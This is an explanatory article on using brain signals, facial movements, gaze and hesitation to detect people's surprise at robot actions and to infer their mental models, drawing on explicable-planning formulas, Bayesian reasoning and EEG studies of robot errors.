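# Brain and bodily signals of surprise as evidence about people's mental models of robots

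## Mental models, expectations and the signals people give off

People who work alongside a robot come to expect certain things of it. When the robot does something else, their brain activity, faces, eyes and hands often show a reaction before they speak. Researchers in human-robot interaction and brain-computer interfaces are trying to detect these reactions, infer what the person expected, and use that to correct or train the robot.

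Suppose a worker and a robot arm are assembling a gearbox at a shared bench. The worker asks for a bearing, but the arm reaches into the parts tray and grips a shaft. Within about half a second, the voltages on the worker's scalp shift in a characteristic way. Her brow drops, her eyes jump from the tray to the gripper and back, and the hand she was holding out stops in mid-air. Then she says "stop". *Mirror Eyes* (2025) reports a similar user study, in which participants told a robot which object to put on which plate. The robot sometimes took the wrong object or chose the wrong plate, and participants called out "stop" when they noticed.

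The spoken "stop" is a deliberate instruction. Everything before it is implicit feedback, which is information a person gives off without intending to instruct the robot. It comes early and requires no effort from the worker, but it is vague, because the robot cannot tell from a lowered brow alone that the worker is reacting to the bearing.

### Expectations and errors

The worker's mental model of the robot is what she believes about its abilities, its goals and its surroundings, and she uses these beliefs to predict what it will do. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a paper on robots that share control with their users, assumes that people hold a model of the world as well as of the robot's capabilities. In the gearbox example, the worker may have held a false belief about either, such as that the arm had understood the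 word "bearing", that its camera could tell a bearing from a shaft, or that the bearings were on the left side of the tray. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) points out that people who misjudge what a robot can perceive and understand have trouble predicting what it will do.

An expectation violation is a robot action that differs from what the person's mental model predicted, whether or not the action was a mistake. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition to detect failures in conversations with robots, uses this idea to separate errors from the system's perspective, which are departures from the behaviour the designers intended, from errors from the user's perspective, which are departures from the user's mental model of how the robot should behave. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by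 a medical robot, makes a similar distinction and counts simple misunderstandings by the user as user-perspective errors, whatever their technical cause.

The errors people perceive in a robot only partly overlap with its actual failures. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory, some participants mistook the robot's tight grip on a cup and its practice of taking two cups at once for errors. Both were deliberate. The tight grip made the hold reliable, and the second cup kept a full one from getting too hot. A robot can also fail at its task without the person beside it noticing anything.

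Rarity is a further complication. *EgoOddball* (2026), a paper on early warning of robot failures, treats rarity, violated expectation, task error and future failure as separate things to detect. A worker who has watched the arm pick the wrong part all morning will come to expect that, and would be surprised if it picked the right one.

### The cost of a plan in someone else's model

Explicable behaviour is behaviour close to what the person expected of the robot. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have given this idea an exact form. They start from two models. One is the robot's own model of its task, M_R, which lists the actions available, what each requires, what each changes and what each costs. The other is the person's model of the robot, M_H, which has the same parts but may fill them in differently. Write C(π,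 M) for the cost of a plan π as reckoned in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in that model. The inexplicability of a plan is then

IE(π) = C(π, M_H) − C*(M_H)

A plan is inexplicable to the degree that its cost in the person's model, M_H, exceeds C*(M_H), the cost of the best plan in that model. A score of zero means that the robot did something the person would have considered optimal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, call a plan explicable if the robot can execute it and its cost in M_H is close to C*(M_H). Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, add that the robot's best plan is inexplicable whenever another plan has a lower cost in the person's model.

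Their running example is a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside with an old map. Suppose the map shows a corridor that leads to the goal in four moves, but rubble has blocked it, so the robot takes a nine-move detour. On the map, the detour costs nine and the best route costs four, so the inexplicability is the difference, five. Now suppose the collapse has opened a gap in a wall and the robot drives through it. On the map, this plan does not reach the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues assign infinite cost to such plans, so the formula gives this seemingly impossible route infinite inexplicability, compared with five for the seemingly wasteful detour.

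There are two ways to bring the score down. The robot can choose a plan nearer to the one the person expects, at some cost to itself, though in the first case above the expected corridor is impassable and no amount of goodwill from the designers will open it. Or the robot can explain. Model reconciliation means explaining a robot's plan by changing the person's mental model until the plan makes sense in it: once the commander learns about the rubble, nine moves is the best anyone could do, and the inexplicability drops to zero. Chakraborti and colleagues combine the two in their 2017 paper by having the planner minimise

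|E| + α × |C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)|

where |E| is the number of changes the explanation makes to the person's model and α is a weight that the designer sets. With a large α the robot keeps to its own best plan and explains more. With a small one it gives up some efficiency and explains less.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) acknowledge in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of work, that cost difference is only the simplest way to measure the gap. It assumes that the robot's designers know how the person weighs costs and that the person cares about nothing else. Other measures compare the plans themselves, for example by the share of actions they do not have in common. Most of this research also assumes that people plan perfectly and so expect the optimal plan, which is surely false of most people most of the time.

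The formula scores a whole plan, whereas a person frowns at a particular moment. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Only the last step is odd. For someone watching live, they suggest scoring each partial plan against the ways the person expects it to continue, which comes closer to what a sensor could pick up. An odd action also surprises people most the first time, so the book discounts the inexplicability of later occurrences. Surprise and inexplicability are therefore related, but they can differ.

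All of this depends on M_H, which is in the person's head, where the robot cannot inspect it. Designers usually assume M_H from the norms of a factory or household, or from a picture of the typical user. Otherwise they estimate it by asking people what they believe, or by having them label the steps of sample plans or score whole plans. These methods are either used before the task starts or interrupt it. An unprompted reaction during the task, at the moment the robot departs from the person's model, would be a useful addition if it carries enough information.

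### The error-related potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity as voltages on the scalp, usually at least several hundred times a second. An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief EEG response that occurs when a person perceives an error, either their own or another agent's. Its classic form comes from experiments in the early 1990s in which people had to respond quickly to a stimulus and sometimes pressed the wrong key. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, describe this form as a negative peak over the front and centre of the head around 80 milliseconds after the mistake, followed by a larger positive wave further back, over the centre and the parietal region, between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

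The meaning of the two parts is less settled than their shape. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, say that the positive wave reflects conscious recognition of the error. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, say that its function is unclear, though apparently related to awareness, and that some error trials lack it. They also report that some researchers see it as having features of the P300, a positive wave that rare stimuli evoke in experiments without errors.

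A peak at 80 milliseconds is possible because time is measured from the person's own key press, and the brain has information about that movement before the person sees any result. With a robot, time is measured from when something becomes visible, so the response comes later, and its timing depends on the kind of error. The table gives examples from the studies that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues collected.

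| Kind of error | What happens | Clock starts at | Reported peaks (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | The person presses the wrong key | The key press | Negative at 80–100, positive at 200–500 |
| Feedback | A signal tells the person that a choice was wrong | The signal | Negative at 230–330 |
| Interaction | The person gives a command and the machine does something else | The machine's visible action | Cursor: positive 200, negative 250, positive 320, negative 450. Robot: negative 200, positive 300 |
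| Observation | The person watches someone or something else make an error | The visible error | Another person: negative 252. Cursor: positive 200, negative 260, positive 330. Robot: positive 300, negative 400 |

The worker at the gearbox had asked for a bearing, so hers would be an interaction error. If she had only been supervising, it would have been an observation error. *Beyond passive observation* reports that the response to other people's errors is smaller and later than the response to one's own, with the negative component between 50 and 350 milliseconds and the positive component closer to 600. Errors by machines seem to evoke much the same response as errors by other people. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reviewed studies of people monitoring an automated system and found that most showed at least one of the two components, at similar latencies.

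There is no one fixed waveform to look for. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to match peaks to kinds of error but gave up because studies with nearly the same task reported different peaks. A negative peak followed by a positive one also doesn't prove that someone perceived an error. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, wrong feedback produced this sequence at about 212 and 418 milliseconds, but correct feedback produced it too, at about 194 and 386 milliseconds.

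For this reason researchers usually average the EEG separately over error trials and correct trials, then subtract the correct average from the error average. The ErrP in most published figures is this difference wave. Subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of trial share, but it leaves in every difference between them, not only the response to the error. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button on error trials and not on correct ones, and the paper acknowledges that brain activity from the button press may account for part of the difference.

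### Face, gaze and hesitation

A facial action unit is a coded movement of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. An ordinary video camera can record it. In the competition data of Cao and colleagues, software estimated for every frame which of 18 action units were present and how strong 17 of them were, along with the position and rotation of the head. At 30 frames a second, there is a new estimate every 33 milliseconds, but the reaction is slower than that. The organisers' baseline models use three-second windows that start half a second apart.

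*Human strategies for correcting ‘human-robot’ errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that reactions to a robot's errors tend to develop through a sequence of facial movements, and that no two participants reacted alike to the same error. Smiling was among the most common responses, so researchers who look only for frowns could miss many reactions. In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to treat such cues as correlates of failure and not to read intrinsic meaning into them, since light, reflexes and tiredness also cause facial movements.

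Gaze measures describe where a person looks, for how long, and how often the eyes move between places such as the task, the robot's gripper and the robot's head. Some studies also measure pupil width. The usual sensor is an eye tracker, which films the eyes under infrared light from a pair of glasses or a bar below a screen. Head direction from ordinary video is a cruder substitute. A single fixation typically lasts a few hundred milliseconds, so one glance at the gripper can be detected well within the first second. Repeated checking takes several seconds to establish, and the pupil takes about a second to widen. Gaze has an advantage over the other signals because it has a direction. The worker looked at the gripper and the tray, which at least narrows down what she was reacting to.

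Hesitation is a pause or slowing in a person's own action, such as a hand stopping in mid-air, a late key press or a hovering tool. It appears over a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds. Motion capture, a depth camera, force sensors in the robot's joints or the time stamps of button presses can record it. Only someone who is doing something can hesitate, so the measure doesn't work for people who are just watching a robot. A person may also pause because they are thinking about something unrelated.

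### From a recording to a judgement

A decoder is a trained classifier that turns a stretch of EEG, video or gaze data into a judgement such as "error perceived". When the input is brain activity that the user does not control voluntarily, the system is called a passive brain-computer interface.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a typical decoder. Its data come from 12 people who watched a robot while 32 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, reduced the recording to 256 samples a second, and took a two-second window from the start of each robot action, which gave 16,384 numbers per window. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish windows labelled "error" from those labelled "non-error". To test whether the decoder worked on new people, they left out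 each participant in turn, trained it on the others, and tested it on the one left out.

The labels record whether the robot made an error on that trial, on the assumption that the person noticed and was surprised. Cao and colleagues also rely on indirect labels in their work with video. Two coders labelled errors from the user's perspective by marking the moments when a user visibly or audibly interrupted to correct the robot. In both cases the decoder is trained to predict something an outsider can observe, which stands in for the person's expectation.

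A decoder in use also has far less data to work with than goes into a published waveform. Averaging over N trials shrinks random noise by a factor of √N, so an average over 100 trials has a tenth of the noise of one trial, but the worker's robot gets only one. Single-trial detection means judging from a single event whether the person perceived an error, and Pires and colleagues list its low accuracy among the main open problems. Most systems therefore begin with a calibration phase, in which the user completes many trials with a known error rate so that the decoder can adapt to that person's brain. They also need a cue for when to analyse the signal. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020) explain in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* that most ErrP decoders examine a fixed window after a specified trigger, and outside the laboratory there is often no trigger.

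Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a decoder when errors are rare. If the robot errs on 20 trials out of 100, a typical rate for these experiments, a decoder that always outputs "no error" is right 80 per cent of the time but detects no errors. A decoder that catches 14 of the 20 errors and correctly passes 64 of the 80 good actions is more useful, yet it is right only 78 per cent of the time.

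Balanced accuracy avoids this trap. It is the average of the hit rate on error events and the correct-rejection rate on non-error events:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate)

The decoder that never reports an error scores ½ × (0 + 100) = 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. The other scores ½ × (70 + 80) = 75 per cent. Balanced accuracy does not change with how often the robot surprises the person (the base rate). This makes it useful for comparing experiments, but it cannot by itself show what share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use.

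Studies report decoder performance on different scales, so their figures are not interchangeable. Cao and colleagues rank competitors by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the hit rate. They also use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen error window higher than a randomly chosen error-free one.

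Whether anyone acted on the output matters just as much. In an offline analysis, researchers decode the signals after recording them, so they can discard a stretch in which the participant blinked, filter the signal using data from after the event, and try several window lengths. A live, or online, system has to produce an output within a second or so from whatever the sensors delivered. If a mistake makes the robot stop for no reason, that can itself surprise the person. Cao and colleagues use an approach between the two. Besides scoring pre-cut windows, they run the decoders over continuous recordings as if the data were arriving live, and count as a hit any alarm that overlaps a labelled error, with a second's tolerance at either end. This tests the decoders under more realistic conditions, though the person in the recording never sees the robot respond to their output.

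A live system can use a detection to stop the robot, undo its last action or ask the person what is wrong. It can also use a detection to teach an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A decoded ErrP can then serve as a penalty. Adding such a term to an existing task reward to guide or speed up learning is called reward shaping. At least five of the thirteen studies of human-robot collaboration that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed analysed the EEG only offline, and all thirteen took place in laboratories.

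## What a surprise signal can and cannot reveal about a mental model

A robot that has detected a surprise still has to work out what the person believed. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The robot starts with a list of candidate models of what may be in the person's head, M_1, M_2 and so on, and gives each a prior probability. When the decoder fires, each candidate gains or loses probability according to how strongly it predicted a detection:

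P(M_i | detection) = P(detection | M_i) × P(M_i) / Σ_j P(detection | M_j) × P(M_j)

To fill in P(detection | M_i), the robot needs the chance s_i that its action would surprise someone who held model M_i. It also needs the decoder's error rates. If the decoder fires on a share h of surprises and a share f of everything else, then

P(detection | M_i) = h × s_i + f × (1 − s_i)

Calibration supplies h and f, and the planning theory can supply s_i, because people expect actions that belong to plans that are best or nearly best in their own model. Hanni and Zhang (2021) assume in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* that the probability of a person expecting a plan falls exponentially with its extra cost over the best plan in that person's model.

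### A door that may be locked

Suppose a robot heads for a door. Under model A the person thinks the door is open, so she is not surprised. Under model B she thinks it is locked, so she is. Let the decoder fire on 80 per cent of surprises and 10 per cent of non-surprises (all the numbers here are invented). Starting from even odds, one detection gives

P(B | detection) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

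With a weak decoder, which fires on 60 per cent of surprises and 40 per cent of non-surprises, a detection raises the probability of B to only 0.60. Each detection multiplies the odds on B by the ratio of the two rates, which is eight for the good decoder and 1.5 for the weak one. Five independent detections from the weak decoder multiply the odds by 7.6, so it takes six to pass the 0.89 that the good decoder reaches with one. These figures also assume even starting odds, which is generous. When surprises are rare, B is far less likely than this after a detection.

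The figure of 0.89 depends on the list having only two entries, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates the designer listed. But the person may think that the robot cannot turn handles, or that it is meant to be fetching something from the other end of the building. Either belief would make the walk to the door just as surprising as believing the door is locked would, and the decoder would fire just as often. Sreedharan and colleagues' account of how people reason about robots includes a catch-all model for behaviour that none of a person's definite ideas can explain. A robot reasoning about people would also benefit from a catch-all model.

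Even a perfect decoder would only divide the candidate mental models into those that predicted the robot's action and those that didn't. Hanni and Zhang build their candidates from features of the task that a person might have wrong, so k features give 2^k models. Their block-stacking test had four features and sixteen models. Telling sixteen models apart takes at least four yes-or-no answers, and four are enough only if each action splits the remaining candidates in half. Guessing games between a person and a robot avoid much of this difficulty because the rules leave few things the person could expect.

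### Surprise, dislike and error

In a third model, C, the person expected the robot to go through the door but did not want it to, perhaps because someone is asleep on the other side. We assume that dislike triggers the decoder as often as surprise does and that the three models have equal priors.

| Model | What the person has in mind | Before | After a detection | After no detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
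| A | The door is open and the robot may use it | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| B | The door is locked | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| C | The door is open but the robot should stay out | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The detection nearly rules out A and leaves B and C equally likely. More detections of the same kind would not separate B from C, because each one multiplies their probabilities by the same number. The robot can infer that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a false belief or a violated preference.

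The assumption that dislike and surprise have the same effect is a plausible simplification. The evidence comes from studies of the feedback-related negativity, a negative peak in the EEG about 250 to 350 milliseconds after a person receives feedback. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, describe a dispute over whether it tracks outcomes that are worse than expected or any violated expectation, pleasant or not. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a more negative response both when people missed a reward and when they escaped a loss, even though escaping a loss is good news. *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* reports larger responses to all unexpected feedback, whether better or worse than the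 person had expected.

Other results point to a mixture. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the response was stronger after "wrong" than after "correct" and stronger when the feedback was unexpected, but the difference between wrong and correct was larger. How researchers measure the response may account for some of the disagreement. According to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, the average voltage tends to depend on whether the feedback is good or bad, whereas the height from peak to peak depends on whether it is expected. But the experiment that found the larger wrong-versus-correct effect used the peak-to-peak measure, so measurement cannot explain all of the disagreement. These experiments used money, electric shocks and other people's opinions, not robots, so their results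 may not carry over in detail, but they give a designer good reason to keep considering model C.

An error in the designers' sense is different from a surprise, and the calculation has no separate term for it. If a software fault sends the robot to the door and the person happened to expect it to go there, there is no surprise to detect. A robot can also surprise people without any fault, by succeeding where they expected it to fail.

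To separate B from C, the robot needs a situation where they predict different things. Suppose the person has watched the robot open the door and go through, and later it heads there again. If she had thought the door was locked (B), she now knows it isn't, so the decoder should fire only 10 per cent of the time. If she wants the robot to stay out (C), she presumably dislikes the second trip as much as the first, so the decoder should still fire 80 per cent of the time. A second detection then raises the probability of C to 0.88, and no detection raises the probability of B to 0.74. This works only if dislike outlasts surprise, which is plausible if she wants the robot to stay out because of a sleeping baby, and less so if its visits are a mild annoyance.

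A person's next action, such as going to look for a key, may tell a robot much more about their mental model than a reaction such as a frown. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent in a grid world, and showed that the participants' actions revealed information about their mental models of the agent.

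### Repetition and timing

Six weak detections took B past 0.89 only because the calculation treated them as independent. In practice, once the person has seen the robot go through the door, she knows that it is open, and from then on the weak decoder fires 40 per cent of the time whatever she originally believed. Later detections therefore carry no information about her original belief, and B stays at 0.60 however often the robot makes the trip. If she learns more slowly, so that her chance of being surprised halves with each repetition, even an endless run of detections cannot take B above about 0.70.

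Sreedharan and colleagues discount repeated inexplicable behaviour by weighting its nth occurrence by γ^(n−1). For a restaurant robot that takes a roundabout route to the tables, they use γ = 0.9, so ten trips together count about 6.5 times as much as the first. They chose that value for a demonstration, without measuring how quickly diners stop noticing.

Hanni and Zhang used questions, not bodily signals, to measure how people revise their beliefs. They recruited 60 people online to monitor a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double. The participants learned that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. After each pick-up, they said what they thought the traffic was like. One group of 20 watched the taxi collect one distant guest and then three nearby ones, and changed their answer from light traffic to heavy. Another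 group watched the most profitable schedule, which alternated between distant and nearby guests, and gave mixed answers.

An observer may revise her model after a single odd action, and two observers may revise it differently. The revision also changes what she expects of other actions. In Hanni and Zhang's example of a robot in a burning building, a supervisor who sees it avoid one corridor near the fire will conclude that it avoids heat, and will then expect a later detour that would otherwise have surprised her. If a robot kept M_H fixed and added up detections of surprise, it would be counting evidence about a model she has since revised.

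Long actions raise a different problem, because the robot has to decide which part of the action caused the surprise. Suppose a robot heading for a door turns at the start, brushes past a chair after two seconds and reaches for the handle after three. An EEG response at 3.4 seconds fits little besides the reach, whereas a lowered brow at that moment could be a reaction to almost anything the robot has done so far. Precise enough timing also gives evidence about the mental model. A person who thinks the door is locked should react when the robot turns towards it, while someone who thought the robot was going to the window beside the door should react only when it reaches for the handle.

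Sometimes a person is surprised by an action the robot has not taken. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives another example, a self-driving car that edges into the next lane before signalling. A passenger might well react as the car starts to edge over, but the car would also have edged over in a perfectly explicable plan. If the robot attributed the reaction to what it was doing at that moment, it would learn not to change lanes.

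### A system that fed EEG into a robot's task planning

In *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed using brain signals in task planning, where a robot decides which actions to take and in what order. Most earlier work had used these signals to control a robot directly. The team came from the Arizona State University laboratory that developed much of the theory of explicable planning. They imagined factory workers with electrodes in their safety helmets, and combined EEG with augmented-reality goggles through which the robot could mark the objects it was about to pick up.

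The EEG half of the system used a commercial headset, the Emotiv EPOC+, and sent its data along two routes. One route, for brief events, sent raw EEG through a message queue (a buffer that passes data between programs) to a program on a remote server. That program extracted features and gave them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which it had trained on labelled recordings. When the classifier recognised an event, the program sent the robot a command such as "stop" through another queue.

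The other route handled moods. The headset's software continuously scores states such as excitement and stress. The system combined these two scores into a reward, which excitement raised and stress lowered, and credited it to whatever action the robot was performing at the time. The total reward was R = R^T + R^H, where R^T came from the task and R^H from the person. In the test scenario, a robot had to build a three-block tower from six blocks, one of which the person needed for something else. The robot was supposed to learn from the person's frustration to leave that block alone.

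Learning this from scratch with a person present would have taken far too many trials, so Chakraborti and colleagues trained the robot in two stages. The robot first learned the task alone in simulation by Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It converged on a five-step solution after about 800 iterations. It then started from those values when learning with the person present.

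The simulated stage worked, and a video shows a person stopping the robot's arm by blinking. Blinks are easy to detect in EEG, but a blink used as a command has nothing to do with surprise, so the video mainly shows that the connection from headset to robot worked. To test the reaction to a real mistake, the team had a robot spell words with lettered blocks and choose a wrong letter, then looked for a P300 in the person's EEG. They report "mixed results" and attribute them to the headset, which has no electrodes over the centre of the head, where the P300 is strongest. Learning with a person in the loop had unresolved convergence problems, although the robot did try new policies in response to the stress signal. Trials with fellow students were encouraging but informal, and the team had yet to run a controlled evaluation.

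They also say that perhaps the biggest obstacle to using such signals widely is the need to know exactly when an event happened. The mood approach avoids this problem by attributing the mood to the entire action, but it doesn't show which part of the action was wrong.

The EEG half of this system contains no M_H. A robot that learned to avoid the sixth block would have no information about whether the person needed it, thought it was broken or just didn't like seeing it moved. This hardly matters for the tower, since leaving the block alone is right in every case, but it would matter a great deal at the door, where a robot that treats every bad reaction as a penalty would give up a good route because of someone's false belief.

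### Asking people to label the plan

Kulkarni and colleagues used the slower method of asking people directly. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of a self-driving car and marked each of its actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. About four drivers judged each of the 40 plans, giving 159 scores. The researchers then trained a regression model to predict the score from three distances between the car's plan and the nearest plan the person would have expected. The first distance compares the sets of actions, the second compares which actions make which others possible, and the third compares the sequence of situations the car passes through. A single distance is not enough because it can miss differences like the late indicator. Both versions of that lane change contain the same actions, so the first distance is zero, even though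 the situations along the way differ.

The best model explained 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for the car and 75 per cent for a delivery robot, for which there were only 40 samples. In a later test with ten people and 13 new driving problems, plans chosen using the learned score were more explicable than the most efficient plans every time.

A label has an advantage over a decoded signal because it belongs to a particular action. It is also given in response to a question about explicability, whereas a brain response might be about anything. But somebody still has to write down the human model first. For the car, a modeller built M_H from the majority answers to eight questions about how such a car should drive, and left out two on which opinion was divided, so the model describes an average driver. For the delivery robot, the modeller gave a high cost in M_H to carrying a drink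 on the same tray as an electronic device, because the drink might spill. A low score for doing so could mean that people did not expect it, or that they expected it and thought it stupid, so B and C are mixed together here as well.

### Who decides what counts as an error

All these calculations assume that somebody knows when a surprise occurred, because Bayes' rule needs a hit rate. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, object that in most studies of robot errors the researcher decides what was an error, whether or not the participants treated it as one. They recorded visitors to a Paris science museum talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot whose chest tablet shows what its speech recognition has picked up. In the two episodes they analyse closely, people first accepted something the robot said or did, such as a handshake, as a fitting response, but began to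 treat it as a failure after reading on the tablet that the robot had misheard them.

If participants miss half of the labelled errors, or notice them only when they read a screen seconds later, a hit rate like the 80 per cent in the door example is the share of labelled errors detected, not the share of surprises. Rudaz and Licoppe go further and argue that nothing is an error until the people involved treat it as one. That seems more persuasive for a handshake than for a robot arm that brings a shaft to someone who asked for a bearing.

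One response is to label errors from participants' behaviour, as Cao and colleagues did with users' interruptions, but this catches only the errors that people bother to correct. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, asked participants directly. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The scripts included interruptions, irrelevant remarks, and answers with too much or too little information. After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to show whether they had perceived a mistake. They marked 27 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges as containing one.

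When the labels came from the users themselves, the best classifier found no signal in their faces. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The same method reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking plainly confused, so it could recognise visible confusion. Janssens and colleagues also showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 human judges, who were right 56 per cent of the time and showed no agreement with one another. An earlier study, with a robot that guided people through a Lego task, had reached 0.66 using failures that its researchers had planned. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the labels alone. The button may also have changed behaviour, as Janssens and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who can report a mistake by pressing a button has less reason to show a reaction on their face.

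### What silence proves

The lack of a reaction is also evidence, but it is weak. With the good decoder and only models A and B, detecting no surprise lowers the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.18. If the person shows her surprise only half the time, the probability falls only to 0.38. In the study by Janssens and colleagues, the judges recognised 50 per cent of the exchanges that users had marked as mistakes and found no mistake in 59 per cent of the rest. Six of the 20 exchanges were mistakes, so a verdict of "no mistake" lowered the probability of a mistake from 30 per cent to about 27 per cent.

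Even if the absence of a surprise signal reliably meant that a person was not surprised, it would show only that the robot did what the person expected. In the taxi study, a third group watched the taxi collect the four most distant guests, a sensible choice in light traffic. This schedule gave them no reason to be surprised and supported their false belief that the roads were clear, while the taxi lost money. A robot that avoids surprising people can leave their mistaken beliefs about it uncorrected indefinitely.

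### Changing the plan, asking or explaining

Each of the three models at the door calls for a different response. If the person thinks the door is locked, the robot should explain that it is open and carry on. If she wants the robot to stay out, it should change its plan. If she has no objection, it should do nothing. Whether it should ask first depends on how sure it is and how bad it would be to ask. Suppose a wrong response is five times as bad as asking a question that settles the matter. The robot should then ask whenever its best guess has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. If A and B are the only possibilities, one detection leaves an 11 per cent chance of error, so the robot can explain without asking. Including C raises that chance to 53 per cent, so the robot should ask.

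Some evidence suggests that surprised people want explanations. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people written scenes about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks it to clear the cups from the table, but it goes to the dishwasher instead. Participants rated their surprise from one to five and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 77 per cent. Participants preferred explanations that gave the circumstances behind the action, such as that the dishwasher was closed and the robot could not open it with its hands full. These explanations scored 4.4 out of five for usefulness, compared with 1.6 for a statement of the robot's overall goal.

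Wang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that triggers explanations for surprising actions. For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect to follow it. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains itself and adds the action to the list, so it explains each pair of consecutive actions only once. Different users can have different lists. These lists are a very simple M_H, and the algorithm assumes that one explanation ends the surprise. It predicts surprise from the lists without a sensor and has so far run only in a software prototype.

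A decoder could check such a list against the person's reactions. If she reacted to an action on the list, that would suggest that the list is wrong about her or that she dislikes what the robot is doing, and the robot could ask her which. Gaze might narrow down the cause before the robot has to ask. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* reports that people in a virtual kitchen looked around differently when they were confused themselves, when the agent made an error, and when the work was going well. A confused user needs help with the task, while a user who has just seen the agent make an error may want an explanation of it.

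## EEG recordings of people watching robots make mistakes

The good decoder in the door example fired on 80 per cent of surprises and 10 per cent of everything else, so one detection multiplied the odds of a false belief by eight. Those numbers were invented, and real ones come mostly from offline experiments, in which people watch or work with a robot that makes planned mistakes and the decoder's output never reaches the robot. Achanccaray and colleagues report average detection accuracies from 54 to 87 per cent in the studies they reviewed, some of which did connect the decoder to the robot. Because the range is so wide, the details of each experiment matter, including what its decoder was actually detecting.

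### Spilled juice and dropped balls

In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of an industrial robot arm pouring orange juice from an opaque container, either into a cup or over the table. The arm's movement and the cup's position were the same in every video, and only the amount of juice in the container differed, so nobody could predict the outcome before the juice appeared. Six men took part, and the analysis included five. Each sat in an electrically shielded cabin with 128 electrodes on his head and watched at least 720 pours, about half of them spills.

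The decoder split the EEG into 35 frequency bands. In each band it identified combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differed most between spills and clean pours, and it passed those strengths to a linear classifier. With frequencies below 20 hertz, its accuracy averaged 62 per cent, where chance was 50. In a second experiment, with usable data from 11 participants, two robots tried to pick up a ball and failed half the time. One was NAO, a small humanoid, and the other was a custom-built machine that looked nothing like a person. The decoder's accuracy in this experiment was 53 per cent.

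Accuracy was significantly above chance for most participants, but with hundreds of trials per person, even a result slightly above chance can be statistically significant. If a decoder is equally accurate on errors and correct actions, detecting an error multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1.6 at 62 per cent accuracy and by 1.1 at 53 per cent. Welke and colleagues cite 80 per cent accuracy as a benchmark for practical use.

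They suggest that the spills may have been easier to decode because a spill looks more different from a clean pour than a dropped ball does from a lifted one, or because people mind a spill more. Either would help the decoder even if no one's expectations were wrong. The juice also became visible 400 to 600 milliseconds earlier in the spills than in the clean pours. There were only ten pouring videos, and each participant saw each one about 72 times, so by the end the spills can hardly have been surprising.

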